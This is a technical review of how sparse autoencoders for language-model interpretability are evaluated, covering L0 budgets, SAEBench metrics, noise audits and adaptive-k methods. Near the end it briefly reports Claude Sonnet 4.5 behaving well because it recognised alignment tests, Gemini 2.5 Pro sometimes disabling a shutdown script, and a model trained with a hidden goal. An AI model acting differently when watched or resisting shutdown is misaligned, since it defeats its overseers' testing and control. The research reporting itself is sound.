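On average, 34 features are active. The recommended autoencoders have 4,096 latents, which is fewer than the number of features, because the same is probably true of autoencoders for language models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five runs per setting.

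Two scores measured feature recovery. One pairs each latent with a different true feature and averages the cosine similarity of the pairs. The other treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and computes an F1 score, which is high only if the latent is usually active when the feature is present and rarely active otherwise.

Matching Pursuit autoencoders were the best at reconstruction but among the worst at recovering features. They pick latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that best fits what is still unexplained. Matryoshka autoencoders recovered features best but reconstructed poorly. They train nested dictionaries, here the first 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents, each of which has to reconstruct the activation by itself. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored about the same as each other.

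In another experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the features overlap more. Reconstruction got worse for every other kind of autoencoder but improved for Matching Pursuit, even though its feature recovery fell. This suggests that Matching Pursuit gets its low error by using accidental overlaps between features to rebuild activations from the wrong latents.

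Raising L0 made latents miss their features less often but also activate more often when the feature was absent, and no L0 kept both kinds of error low. The best F1 score was about 0.88. Classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the same activations, so most of the shortfall from a perfect score comes from the autoencoders, not from information missing from the activations.

For further tests, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso fixed L0 at 25 because it suited most of the autoencoders. That is below the true value of 34, probably because 4,096 latents cannot cover all the features. Researchers have since used the benchmark to check other tests too, as in the audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*.

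### Matching the true L0 may not be enough

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) found that autoencoders can fail even with the correct settings. Its synthetic data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, and a feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

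When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka also recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three recovered 7–9%. In the second test, all four had an FVE of about 0.71, so they would be at nearly the same point on a sparsity–fidelity plot.

This result is some evidence against variable budgets. The number of active features varied between inputs, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 in the first test, yet the one selector with a fixed count did best. Korznikov and colleagues think a strict limit on every input leaves training less room to find alternative dictionaries. If so, the variable budget that helps BatchTopK reconstruct activations could also lead it to learn the wrong features. The features in these tests were independent, however,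 so the result may not hold for the correlated features of a language model.

They also ran the same four kinds of autoencoder on *SynthSAEBench*, with $k$ set to 20 and 100. Each score is the average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent.

| Autoencoder | $k = 20$ | $k = 100$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 |
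| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 |

Every kind of sparse autoencoder did better at an L0 of 100, about three times the true L0 of about 34, than at 20. That fits the claim that too few active latents do more harm than too many. But without a test near 34, these results cannot show whether recovery peaks there. Matryoshka came last in these tests, after coming first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's. The two groups used different training settings and scores, and the ranking evidently depends on these choices even when the true features are known.

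### Other problems with the curve

A sparsity–fidelity curve can also mislead for reasons unrelated to the true L0. Gao et al. and Karvonen et al. both mention an infinitely wide autoencoder with $k = 1$, which is similar to the dictionary in the discussion of description length that has one entry per activation. No autoencoder could beat it on the curve, but each of its latents would represent a whole activation instead of one of its parts.

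A milder version of this affects real comparisons if dictionary size is not held constant. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the error of TopK autoencoders on GPT-4 from the number of latents and $k$. With $k = 32$, it predicts that a dictionary of 16,384 latents leaves about 51% of the variance unexplained, and that one of about a million leaves 36%. The smaller dictionary would need a $k$ of over 500 to reach 36%, if the formula still holds there. A plot of error against L0 would show a large improvement without showing that one dictionary was 64 times as large. For this reason, Gao and colleagues say that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is not fair.

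A method may also outperform others in only part of the range. In the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, most of the gaps between selectors were below an L0 of 100. If the correct L0 for a layer of Gemma 2 2B is about 200, the selectors differ most where L0 is too low. There, a selector could have lower error because it is better at mixing features.

### Whether real models have a true L0

In the toy models, the true L0 is known because researchers defined the features. For a language model, there may not be a single correct number. If a token refers to a golden retriever, "golden retriever", "dog" and "animal" could count as three active features or one. *SynthSAEBench* would count three, but its designers chose to count that way. Some concepts may also not be single directions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not test such cases.

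The proxy also relies on true features being nearly at right angles, so that similarity between latents is a sign of mixing. If a model represents "dog" and "cat" with similar directions because the concepts are related, the correct dictionary will also contain similar latents, and the dictionary with the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$ might be wrong.

The L0 that scores best also varies by task. Karvonen and colleagues found that a lower L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret, while two tests of how well latents separate concepts favoured values above 400. They conclude that no single L0 is best for every task and suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, which is below the estimate of 200 or more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could reply that the tests are imperfect and that a good one would peak at the true L0, but their own evidence from language models relies on the peak in one such test.

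Karvonen and colleagues accept that the curve is not sufficient for judging an autoencoder. They also claim that doing well on it is necessary, but the toy models cast doubt on this because the true dictionary does badly whenever L0 is too low. It still makes sense to require low error at a generous L0, since the true dictionary reconstructs activations well once it can use enough latents. An autoencoder that fails this weaker requirement is probably missing features.

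## The case for judging sparse autoencoders by task performance

People train sparse autoencoders for tasks such as detecting a concept in a model's activations or removing gender bias from a classifier. On one view, the best dictionary is the one that does these tasks best, whatever its L0, and researchers don't need to settle whether language models have a true number of active features. Someone who wants to detect French text will use the latent for French and ignore the others, so it hardly matters whether 30 or 300 of them are active. L0 is then a training setting like the learning rate, and researchers can compare each method at the L0 where it works best.

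### SAEBench

Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench because most papers on new autoencoders relied on the sparsity–fidelity curve. The benchmark has eight metrics, and several use simple classifiers called probes.

| Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | how well the language model predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can describe a latent and then use the description to predict which texts activate it |
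| Sparse probing | how accurately a probe detects a labelled concept from only $k$ latents |
| Feature absorption | how often a latent for a general concept stays inactive because a more specific latent covers for it |
| Unlearning | how far suppressing some latents removes knowledge of dangerous biology without harming other knowledge |
| RAVEL | whether editing latents can change one fact about Paris, such as its country, but not another, such as its language |
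| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | how far removing $N$ gender latents repairs a profession probe trained only on male professors and female nurses |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether removing the $N$ latents most important to one class harms only that class's probe |

The benchmark covers over 200 autoencoders of seven kinds, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. Four kinds use the selectors described at the start. The other three are Matryoshka, Gated and P-annealing. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how large its value is. P-annealing changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training.

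Many of the scores still depend strongly on L0, so Karvonen and colleagues plot each score against L0 values from 20 to about 1,000. They advise anyone proposing a new method to train several autoencoders with L0 between 20 and 200, along with directly comparable baselines, because an apparent improvement may otherwise come only from a difference in L0.

### Better reconstruction without better task scores

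At L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. But TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders recovered more of the language model's loss. A researcher who looked only at the sparsity–fidelity curve would have rejected the autoencoders that did best on most of the metrics.

Absorption helps explain this. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for "mammal" and another for "pig". Every text about pigs activates both. The autoencoder can use one fewer latent on these texts if the "pig" latent also adds the "mammal" direction and the "mammal" latent stays inactive. Reconstruction is just as good and L0 is lower, so the dictionary moves to a better position on the curve. But anyone who uses the "mammal" latent as a detector will miss every text about pigs. Matryoshka training discourages this because its small inner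 dictionaries have to reconstruct activations without the more specific latents outside them.

Karvonen and colleagues found the same conflict when they increased the dictionary size from 4,000 to 65,000. Scores for loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every kind of autoencoder. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka, and SCR got worse for most.

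Matryoshka's lead often disappeared above an L0 of 200, and its advantage on SCR did not appear on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and genders less clearly. ReLU autoencoders were the worst at recovering loss, but those with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200 had the best scores on probing with a single latent. ReLU is therefore the better choice for someone who needs one good detector and does not care about L0, while Matryoshka is better for someone who wants an L0 below 200.

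### The budgets that tasks set

Judging sparse autoencoders by task performance replaces one budget with another, since a probe may read only $k$ latents and SCR and TPP may remove only $N$. Karvonen and colleagues used $k$ values of 1, 2 and 5, and $N$ values from 5 to 500. They based their main SCR and TPP results on $N = 20$ because a person could still inspect that many latents by hand.

The SCR score is

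$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where $A_{\text{biased}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy on balanced data, $A_{\text{ablated}}$ is its accuracy after the removal of $N$ latents, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on the intended concept. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60% to 74%, and the best probe reaches 95%, the score is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4.

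The choice of $N$ can determine the winner. Suppose dictionary A represents gender with 5 latents and dictionary B spreads it evenly over 50:

| $N$ | Gender removed, A | Unrelated latents removed, A | Gender removed, B | Unrelated latents removed, B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 50 | 100% | 45 | 100% | 0 |

A does better at $N = 5$. At $N = 50$, B may score higher, because the test also removes 45 of A's latents that have nothing to do with gender. Most people would prefer A, so a large $N$ can penalize the property they want.

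Karvonen and colleagues found that differences between kinds of autoencoder were fairly stable from $N = 5$ to $N = 50$ but did not hold at $N = 500$. In probing, they found that autoencoders' advantage over principal components (the directions in which activations vary most) grew substantially as $k$ rose from 1 to 5.

These budgets limit how many latents a person needs for one concept, not how many are active on one input. SAEBench also averages each latent over all the tokens of a text before applying its probes. Either of the two methods described at the start, one with 32 latents on every token and the other with 8 or 56, could therefore get the better probing score, and the score would not show how they divided their latents among tokens.

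### Noise in the scores

In the May 2026 audit *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin examined five SAEBench metrics and a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. He first ran every evaluation five times on the same *Gemma Scope* autoencoder, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the five scores is noise.

If one run's score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the 95% threshold uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

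$$\text{minimum reliable difference} = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Mean score | Minimum reliable difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probing, 113 datasets, $k = 1$ | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 113 datasets, $k = 5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, $k = 1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, $k = 5$ | 0.852 | 0.012 |
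| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, $N = 10$ | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, $N = 500$ | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, $N = 50$ | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, $N = 500$ | 0.345 | 0.039 |

Mean TPP at $N = 10$, the usual setting, was 0.025. The same formula gives a threshold of about 0.04, so one autoencoder could score twice as high as another by chance.

Averaging several runs of each autoencoder lowers the threshold. With three runs, the audit's formula gives about $2.3\,s$, although the paper reports roughly $1.6\,s$. The thresholds come from one autoencoder, and $s$ varied by up to a factor of two across the four that Chanin tested.

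### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B for 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. TPP fell as training went on in all four when $N$ was 50 or more. SCR also fell at large $N$, and in both BatchTopK autoencoders at $N = 10$, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens, so someone relying on TPP and SCR would stop training early.

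A falling score alone does not prove that a test is bad. These autoencoders had $k = 50$ or $k = 100$, well below the 200 to 250 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had estimated for the same layer, so training could have been making their latents worse. But they improved steadily at probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL, so a general decline in quality is unlikely.

Synthetic data gives a more direct check. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders, five kinds at seven L0 levels, on SynthSAEBench, whose true features are known. Chanin then ranked the autoencoders by each test and compared each ranking with how closely their latents matched the true features. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

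| Test | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probing for single features ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracked the ground truth reasonably well at every $k$. TPP failed one of the two checks at each of its three budgets. At $N = 10$ it rose during training but had no relation to the true features, while at 100 and 500 it had some relation to them but fell during training. TPP also tracked quality better when the test used features too rare for the dictionaries to include, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.75, which suggests that it measures something other than how well a dictionary separates the concepts it has learned.

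Chanin also scored a perfect dictionary made from the true features, and it ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones even at $N = 10$, where SCR otherwise looks acceptable. This is probably the same problem as with dictionary A above. A perfect dictionary needs only one or two latents for the unwanted concept, so most of the ten latents that the test removes are unrelated to it. This could also explain why better dictionaries scored worse when $N$ was 100 or 500. On altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation at $N = 10$ ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each correlation was calculated from only five trained autoencoders.

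Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP and SCR, two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best. This weakens the case for Matryoshka only slightly. Karvonen and colleagues report leads of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. The *Gemma Scope* autoencoder scored 0.26 on SCR at $N = 20$, and a 30% lead over that score would be about 0.08, well above the noise threshold of about 0.03. SCR's correlation with the truth was still positive at $N = 20$. Matryoshka also led on RAVEL and sparse probing, which did better in the audit.

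### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Researchers usually want to compare autoencoders that differ in one detail. To test whether the benchmark supports such comparisons, Chanin trained four Matryoshka variants that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step sampled, using three seeds for each variant. For each of 34 metrics, Chanin calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the variant, how much from the seed and how much from fluctuations between checkpoints.

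The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 metrics, a level that pure noise would exceed less than once in a thousand times. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of latents in use. The other three are RAVEL's overall score and the 113-dataset probing suite with $k = 1$ and $k = 5$. For nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at $N = 10$, each of the three training seeds gave a different best variant. That is fewer than the about 13 of 34 (38%) expected if winners were chosen at random.

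The variants may also be almost equally good, in which case a sound test should not separate them by much. Even the reliable metrics ranked different variants first. The variant with one sampled dictionary had the best reconstruction in all three runs, while the variant with two scored best on the 113-dataset suite with $k = 5$. Across the informative metrics, the average correlation between rankings was 0.08 for these variants, compared with 0.44 for the four more different autoencoders. For probing on five datasets, the correlation between the rankings at $k = 1$ and $k = 10$ was −0.4.

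The 113-dataset suite was the most reliable of the task metrics. It had very little noise, its scores rose throughout training, and it separated both groups of autoencoders better than most. Chanin credits the larger number of datasets and more careful probe fitting. The synthetic test used its own 92 tasks, so it supports probing in general, not this suite specifically.

Probing also uses only the encoder, so it misses damage to the decoder. When Chanin shuffled a decoder so that each latent added some other latent's direction, the suite's probing score stayed at 0.881, and the automated interpretability score did not change either. Such a dictionary would be useless for steering. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and TPP and SCR fell to about zero. Despite their faults, TPP and SCR test the decoder, which probing, the most reliable metric, does not.

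The audit also has limits. The training experiments used one language model, and the longer ones trained each autoencoder only once. Three seeds are barely enough to separate sources of variation. Chanin could not check RAVEL or automated interpretability against known features because both need real text. SynthSAEBench is also only one way of imitating a language model.

### Comparison with random dictionaries

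A reliable test could still give high scores to a dictionary that has learned little. Korznikov and colleagues checked this by fixing part of an autoencoder at random values and training the rest. They used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, with L0 from 80 to 320. These are the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, at an L0 of 160:

| Autoencoder | FVE | Probing, $k = 1$ | RAVEL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
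| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept close to its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen at random directions | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen at random directions | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders and that current metrics cannot show that a dictionary is meaningful. They describe this as a criticism of the metrics, not of sparse autoencoders. The baselines do well partly because the dictionary is large. Among 73,728 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, and the probe uses the best one. RAVEL trains a mask that selects which latents to edit, which can make up for poor latents.

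However, the claim that the baselines match the fully trained autoencoder is too strong, because no single baseline does well on everything. The one that matches it on RAVEL is clearly behind on probing, and the one closest to it on probing is far behind on RAVEL. Across all models and layers in the three-run comparisons, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 tests on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

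The baseline that does best overall is also less random than it sounds. Its decoder directions must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions $r$. That permits

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. A latent can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with a feature it needs to represent, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have one of about 0.02. This baseline can learn a great deal. Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.31. The RAVEL score fell only to 0.681 and the probing score to 0.637.

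Every baseline also had some trained parts. Chanin's audit included an autoencoder with entirely random weights and a matched L0, which did worse than the real one on all six tests. It still scored 0.745 on the 113-dataset probing suite, against 0.881 for the real autoencoder, so a random dictionary can achieve a probing score that may look respectable.

### The token where researchers measure an effect

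Researchers often test whether a latent matters by switching it off and measuring how much the model's prediction changes. A latent is active on many tokens, so they usually measure at the token where it is most active. Noël (2026) points out in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* that this token depends on the dictionary. Two dictionaries may contain nearly the same latent but have it most active on different tokens, so their scores come from different places in the text.

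Noël matched similar latents across six Gemma Scope autoencoders for the same layer. For any two autoencoders, the matched latents had their largest values on the same token only 30% to 48% of the time. Even among near-identical latents, the highest rate was about 60%.

To measure the effect on scores, Noël trained six TopK autoencoders from the same starting weights, so that latent 1 in one corresponds to latent 1 in the others. Each differed in one training choice, such as the learning rate or the value of $k$. Researchers comparing such autoencoders attribute some of the variation in scores to differences in what the same latent does in each one. On Gemma 2 2B, this part was 7.6% of the variance when Noël measured each autoencoder at its own tokens, and indistinguishable from zero when all six were measured at the same tokens. On Gemma 3 1B, it fell from 11.9% to 2.4%, or to 6.3% under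 another reasonable rule for choosing the shared tokens.

Most of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries came from the choice of token, but this disagreement was a modest part of the total variation. Differences between tokens for the same latent in the same dictionary accounted for more, at 67% of the variance in the controlled design. With sixteen times as much text, the dictionaries' agreement on the top token fell from 18% to 10% on Gemma 2 2B, because there were more tokens on which they could differ.

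The size of the intervention also affects the result, because switching off a latent with a large value changes the activation more, which usually changes the prediction more. Noël compared the rarest latents in a trained dictionary with equally rare ones in a random dictionary. The trained latents had about 0.7 times the raw effect of the random ones, but about 1.7 times the effect per unit of change to the activation. Both differences were statistically significant, so a paper could report either conclusion from the same data.

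These results apply to experiments that switch off one latent and measure the size of the effect. Noël makes no claim about RAVEL, but the results do cover the comparison of BatchTopK and *Gemma Scope* latents in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*. That paper, one of five whose reporting Noël checked, does not state the token position.

### Google DeepMind's case for concrete problems

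In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued for going further than benchmarks like SAEBench. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting from a problem that matters for AI safety, then choosing a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models that would show progress on that problem. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents this approach as a shift away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

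The team's main example is its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The team now thinks it learned little from this, because nobody knew how low the error needed to be. Zero error would be wonderful but is unrealistic, and no one could use a small improvement to predict what the autoencoder would be good for.

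The team learned more from testing autoencoders on tasks. It had predicted that probes built on a few latents would work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. But autoencoders did help researchers find things they were not looking for, such as signs that a model represents whether it knows about a person or place. The team concluded that autoencoders are useful for discovery, but that someone who already knows what to look for should build a dataset for it instead. It then made research on autoencoders a lower priority.

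A problem at Anthropic is an example of what the team means by a concrete task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in alignment tests because it had become good at recognizing them as tests. Researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better than directions from simpler methods. SAEBench would not have revealed this, since it mainly compares autoencoders with one another. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that other methods beat autoencoders on several of its tasks.

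The main objection is that a task score can hide why a method works. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply published as a blog post, points out that interpretability methods have extra overhead and must compete with methods that ignore a model's internals. Research then survives by scoring well enough rather than by producing understanding. The post argues that the two goals cannot share a research programme and tells researchers to "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric".

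The random baselines give this objection some support. An autoencoder with frozen random decoder directions scored 0.554 on RAVEL, so an edit can often work even if the dictionary hasn't learned the right directions. In another example, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning, guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it, and clarified the prompt, after which the model always complied. The team answered its question without looking inside the network, so its success isn't evidence about any dictionary.

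*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* anticipates part of this objection. It warns that optimizing too hard for a proxy can defeat the proxy's purpose, as with a lie detector that catches only models that openly write "I should lie now". It also argues that tasks can test understanding directly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the work on Sonnet 4.5, finds tasks most useful at the end of a project, to check an explanation from open-ended exploration.

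Finding a hidden goal is also a better test than probing when explanation size varies by input. If investigators have a fixed amount of time, an autoencoder that activates 300 latents on the important tokens will take up more of it than one that activates 30, unless the extra latents help them find the answer. Their success rate would reflect both effects, so no one would have to decide in advance how heavily to penalize each additional latent.

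## Whether larger budgets go to richer inputs or to larger activations

Variable budgets make sense if the extra latents go to inputs with more to explain. BatchTopK and JumpReLU don't ensure this, because they keep every pre-activation above a threshold. A pre-activation can be large either because the activation closely matches a latent's direction or because the activation has a large norm $\|x\|$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

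In the earlier two-token example, token B started with 16 times as much error as token A, but the two tokens were equally hard to explain relative to their starting errors. B's activation could have been A's multiplied by four, which multiplies squared error by 16. B would then have received extra latents only because its activation was larger, not because it had richer content.

### Counts set by a complexity score

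Some autoencoders choose how many features to activate for each input from an estimate of its complexity. For *AdaptiveK*, Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini rate the complexity of 250,000 passages from 0 to 10. The rating is a weighted average of six scores: conceptual density (25%), vocabulary (20%), syntax (20%), and specialist knowledge, reasoning and reliance on outside context (35% combined).

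They then trained a linear probe to predict the rating from the language model's activation at a passage's last token. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.72 on Pythia-70M and 0.81 at the best layer of Gemma 2 2B. The autoencoder itself is a TopK autoencoder whose $k$ depends on the predicted rating $\hat{c}$:

$$k(x) = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-6(\hat{c}/10 - 0.5)}}$$

A passage with a predicted rating of 3.18 gets 95 latents, and one with a predicted rating of 8.91 gets 294.

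Yao and colleagues plot the ratings against the counts and treat the rising line as support for their method. But the formula turns higher predicted ratings into higher counts, so the line would rise even if complex passages needed no extra latents, and the plot tests the probe's predictions instead. A better test would give every passage the same number of latents and check whether the unexplained share rises with the rating.

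The rating is independent of the autoencoder in one sense, since GPT-4.1-mini is given only the text. However, the rating describes a whole passage, while the count applies to one activation at the passage's last token, which might be a comma even if the passage comes from a difficult physics paper. On Gemma 2 9B, the count was already 267 at the tenth token and only 290 at the thousandth. The probe's prediction, $\hat{c} = w \cdot x + b$, can also depend on the activation's size as well as its direction, and Yao and colleagues did not control for size.

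They did vary how strongly the count responds to the rating, using Gemma 2 2B:

| Range of counts | Mean count | Explained variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 143 to 225 | 188 | 0.738 |
| 118 to 267 | 203 | 0.741 |
| 96 to 291 | 214 | 0.743 |
| 80 to 304 | 222 | 0.743 |
| 58 to 315 | 232 | 0.742 |

The wider spread in latent counts seems to have contributed nothing to reconstruction, though it should have helped noticeably if complex passages needed many more latents than simple ones. With the wider ranges, explained variance rose by only 0.004, while the mean count rose by 44. In another experiment, a higher maximum raised the mean count from 214 to 313 and explained variance from 0.743 to 0.768. At that rate, 44 extra latents alone would have added about 0.01.

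### AdaptiveK's claim to go beyond the frontier

Yao and colleagues report that AdaptiveK reconstructed activations better than seven other kinds of autoencoder at equal sparsity. At most, this could show that earlier methods had not reached the Pareto frontier. AdaptiveK cannot go beyond the frontier, as they claim when they write that it "transcends traditional Pareto Frontier", because the frontier is the set of best attainable points.

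Yao and colleagues trained the other autoencoders on the same 250,000 activations, about 15 for each of the 16,384 latents. One pass through them takes only 122 training steps. Karvonen and colleagues used 500 million tokens for SAEBench, 2,000 times as many. The plots therefore compare methods after very little training, and the ranking could change with more training.

AdaptiveK's lead over TopK also can't come from allocation alone. AdaptiveK never uses more than 320 latents, yet it had lower error than TopK at every $k$ tested, including 320 and 640. A TopK autoencoder with $k = 320$ gives every passage at least as many latents as AdaptiveK does, so its error would be no higher if the two dictionaries were equally good. AdaptiveK must have learned a better dictionary from the limited data, for reasons that may have little to do with complexity.

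### Counts predicted by a small network

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSAE*, do without ratings. A small network reads each activation and predicts a count $\hat{k}$ between 0 and twice the target $k$. For most of training, a smooth version of TopK gives the latents weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $\hat{k}$, which lets the reconstruction error provide a gradient for the network. A penalty limits the mean count:

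$$S = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta(\mathbb{E}[\hat{k}] - k)}\right)$$

With $\beta = 5$, the penalty is close to zero while the mean is below the target, then rises by about 1 for each extra latent. Because the penalty depends only on the mean, one input can have more latents without increasing the penalty if another has fewer. Near the end of training, the researchers freeze the network and switch to ordinary TopK.

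SoftSAE does not define complexity separately. Stępień and colleagues write that the count "correlates closely with both visual and textual complexity", but they give examples rather than a correlation coefficient. For embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text, the pictures with the lowest counts showed single objects, often birds, on plain backgrounds. Those with the highest counts contained writing or several objects.

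They also removed content from complex images, and the count fell. Blurring, cropping and filling in the background lowered it more than black rectangles did, perhaps because the rectangles add sharp edges. This is better evidence than the examples because it compares versions of the same image. But removing content may also change the size of the embedding, which could lower the count by itself.

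If SoftSAE's counts matched what each input needs, it should reconstruct activations better than TopK. On Gemma 2 2B it did slightly worse:

| Autoencoder | Mean L0, $k = 80$ | FVE | Mean L0, $k = 160$ | FVE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TopK | 80.0 | 0.882 | 160.0 | 0.904 |
| BatchTopK | 75.6 | 0.882 | 150.6 | 0.904 |
| SoftSAE | 74.4 | 0.874 | 152.7 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 75.0 | 0.869 | 149.3 | 0.892 |

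On CLIP embeddings, SoftSAE performed about as well as TopK. Its smooth selection may reduce accuracy somewhat and hide a benefit from better counts. At $k = 80$, SoftSAE's feature absorption score was 0.093, lower than BatchTopK's 0.116 and TopK's 0.159 but far higher than Matryoshka's 0.015.

Stępień and colleagues call the variation in BatchTopK's counts "largely incidental", since several high pre-activations may reflect redundancy or noise. The earlier histogram of those counts cannot settle this, because it does not show what the counts vary with.

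### Size and a shared threshold

Leaving aside the encoder's bias, latent $i$ has a pre-activation of

$$w_i \cdot x = \|w_i\|\,\|x\|\cos(w_i, x)$$

Doubling the activation doubles every pre-activation, so more latents pass a fixed threshold, even though the activation points in the same direction and matches each latent only as well as before.

In the earlier selector example, BatchTopK gave three latents to the token with pre-activations of 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 and one to the token with 2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Multiplying the second token's activation by 20 raises its pre-activations to 40, 8, 6 and 2. BatchTopK then keeps 40, 8, 6 and 5, so the first token gets one latent and the second gets three. TopK with $k = 2$ keeps the same latents in both cases.

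*Priors in Time* (2025) expresses this difference in terms of $\lambda$, the minimum benefit that a latent must provide in the allocation problem. BatchTopK has one $\lambda$ for all the inputs in a batch, while TopK in effect has a separate one for each input. Larger activations therefore raise the number of active latents under BatchTopK but not under TopK. They also raise it under JumpReLU, because its thresholds differ between latents but not between inputs.

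Favouring large activations is correct if the goal is to minimize total squared error, because large activations have more error to remove. It is harder to justify if the goal is to explain what a model does, since most transformers rescale activations before each layer processes them. Naihin and Stambler tested this in Qwen3-8B by swapping either the directions or the sizes of activations between random tokens. Swapping directions changed the model's output 87 to 2,560 times as much as swapping sizes, depending on the layer. Size still has some effect, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and the same addition changes the direction of a large activation less than that of a small one.

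### Whether larger activations contain more

Size might be a reasonable guide to content. Suppose an activation is a sum of features with strengths $f_i$ and directions at right angles to each other. Then

$$\|x\|^2 = \sum_i f_i^2$$

and a large activation must contain more features, stronger features or both. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, build a selector on this relation. It chooses the number of latents for each input so that the norm of their values matches the norm of the activation. Activation size therefore helps to set the budget by design. They report reconstruction comparable to TopK's without having to choose $k$.

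Their theorem allows directions that are not exactly at right angles, but its guarantee is very weak for a real dictionary. With 16,384 latents, the upper bound on $\|f\|^2$ is finite only if no two directions have a cosine similarity above about 0.00006, which is impossible for that many directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions. The relation may still hold roughly in practice, but it cannot distinguish many weak features from a few strong ones.

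*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives some indirect support for a link between an activation's size and its content. Selecting training activations for diversity favored large ones, as one would expect if large activations are more varied.

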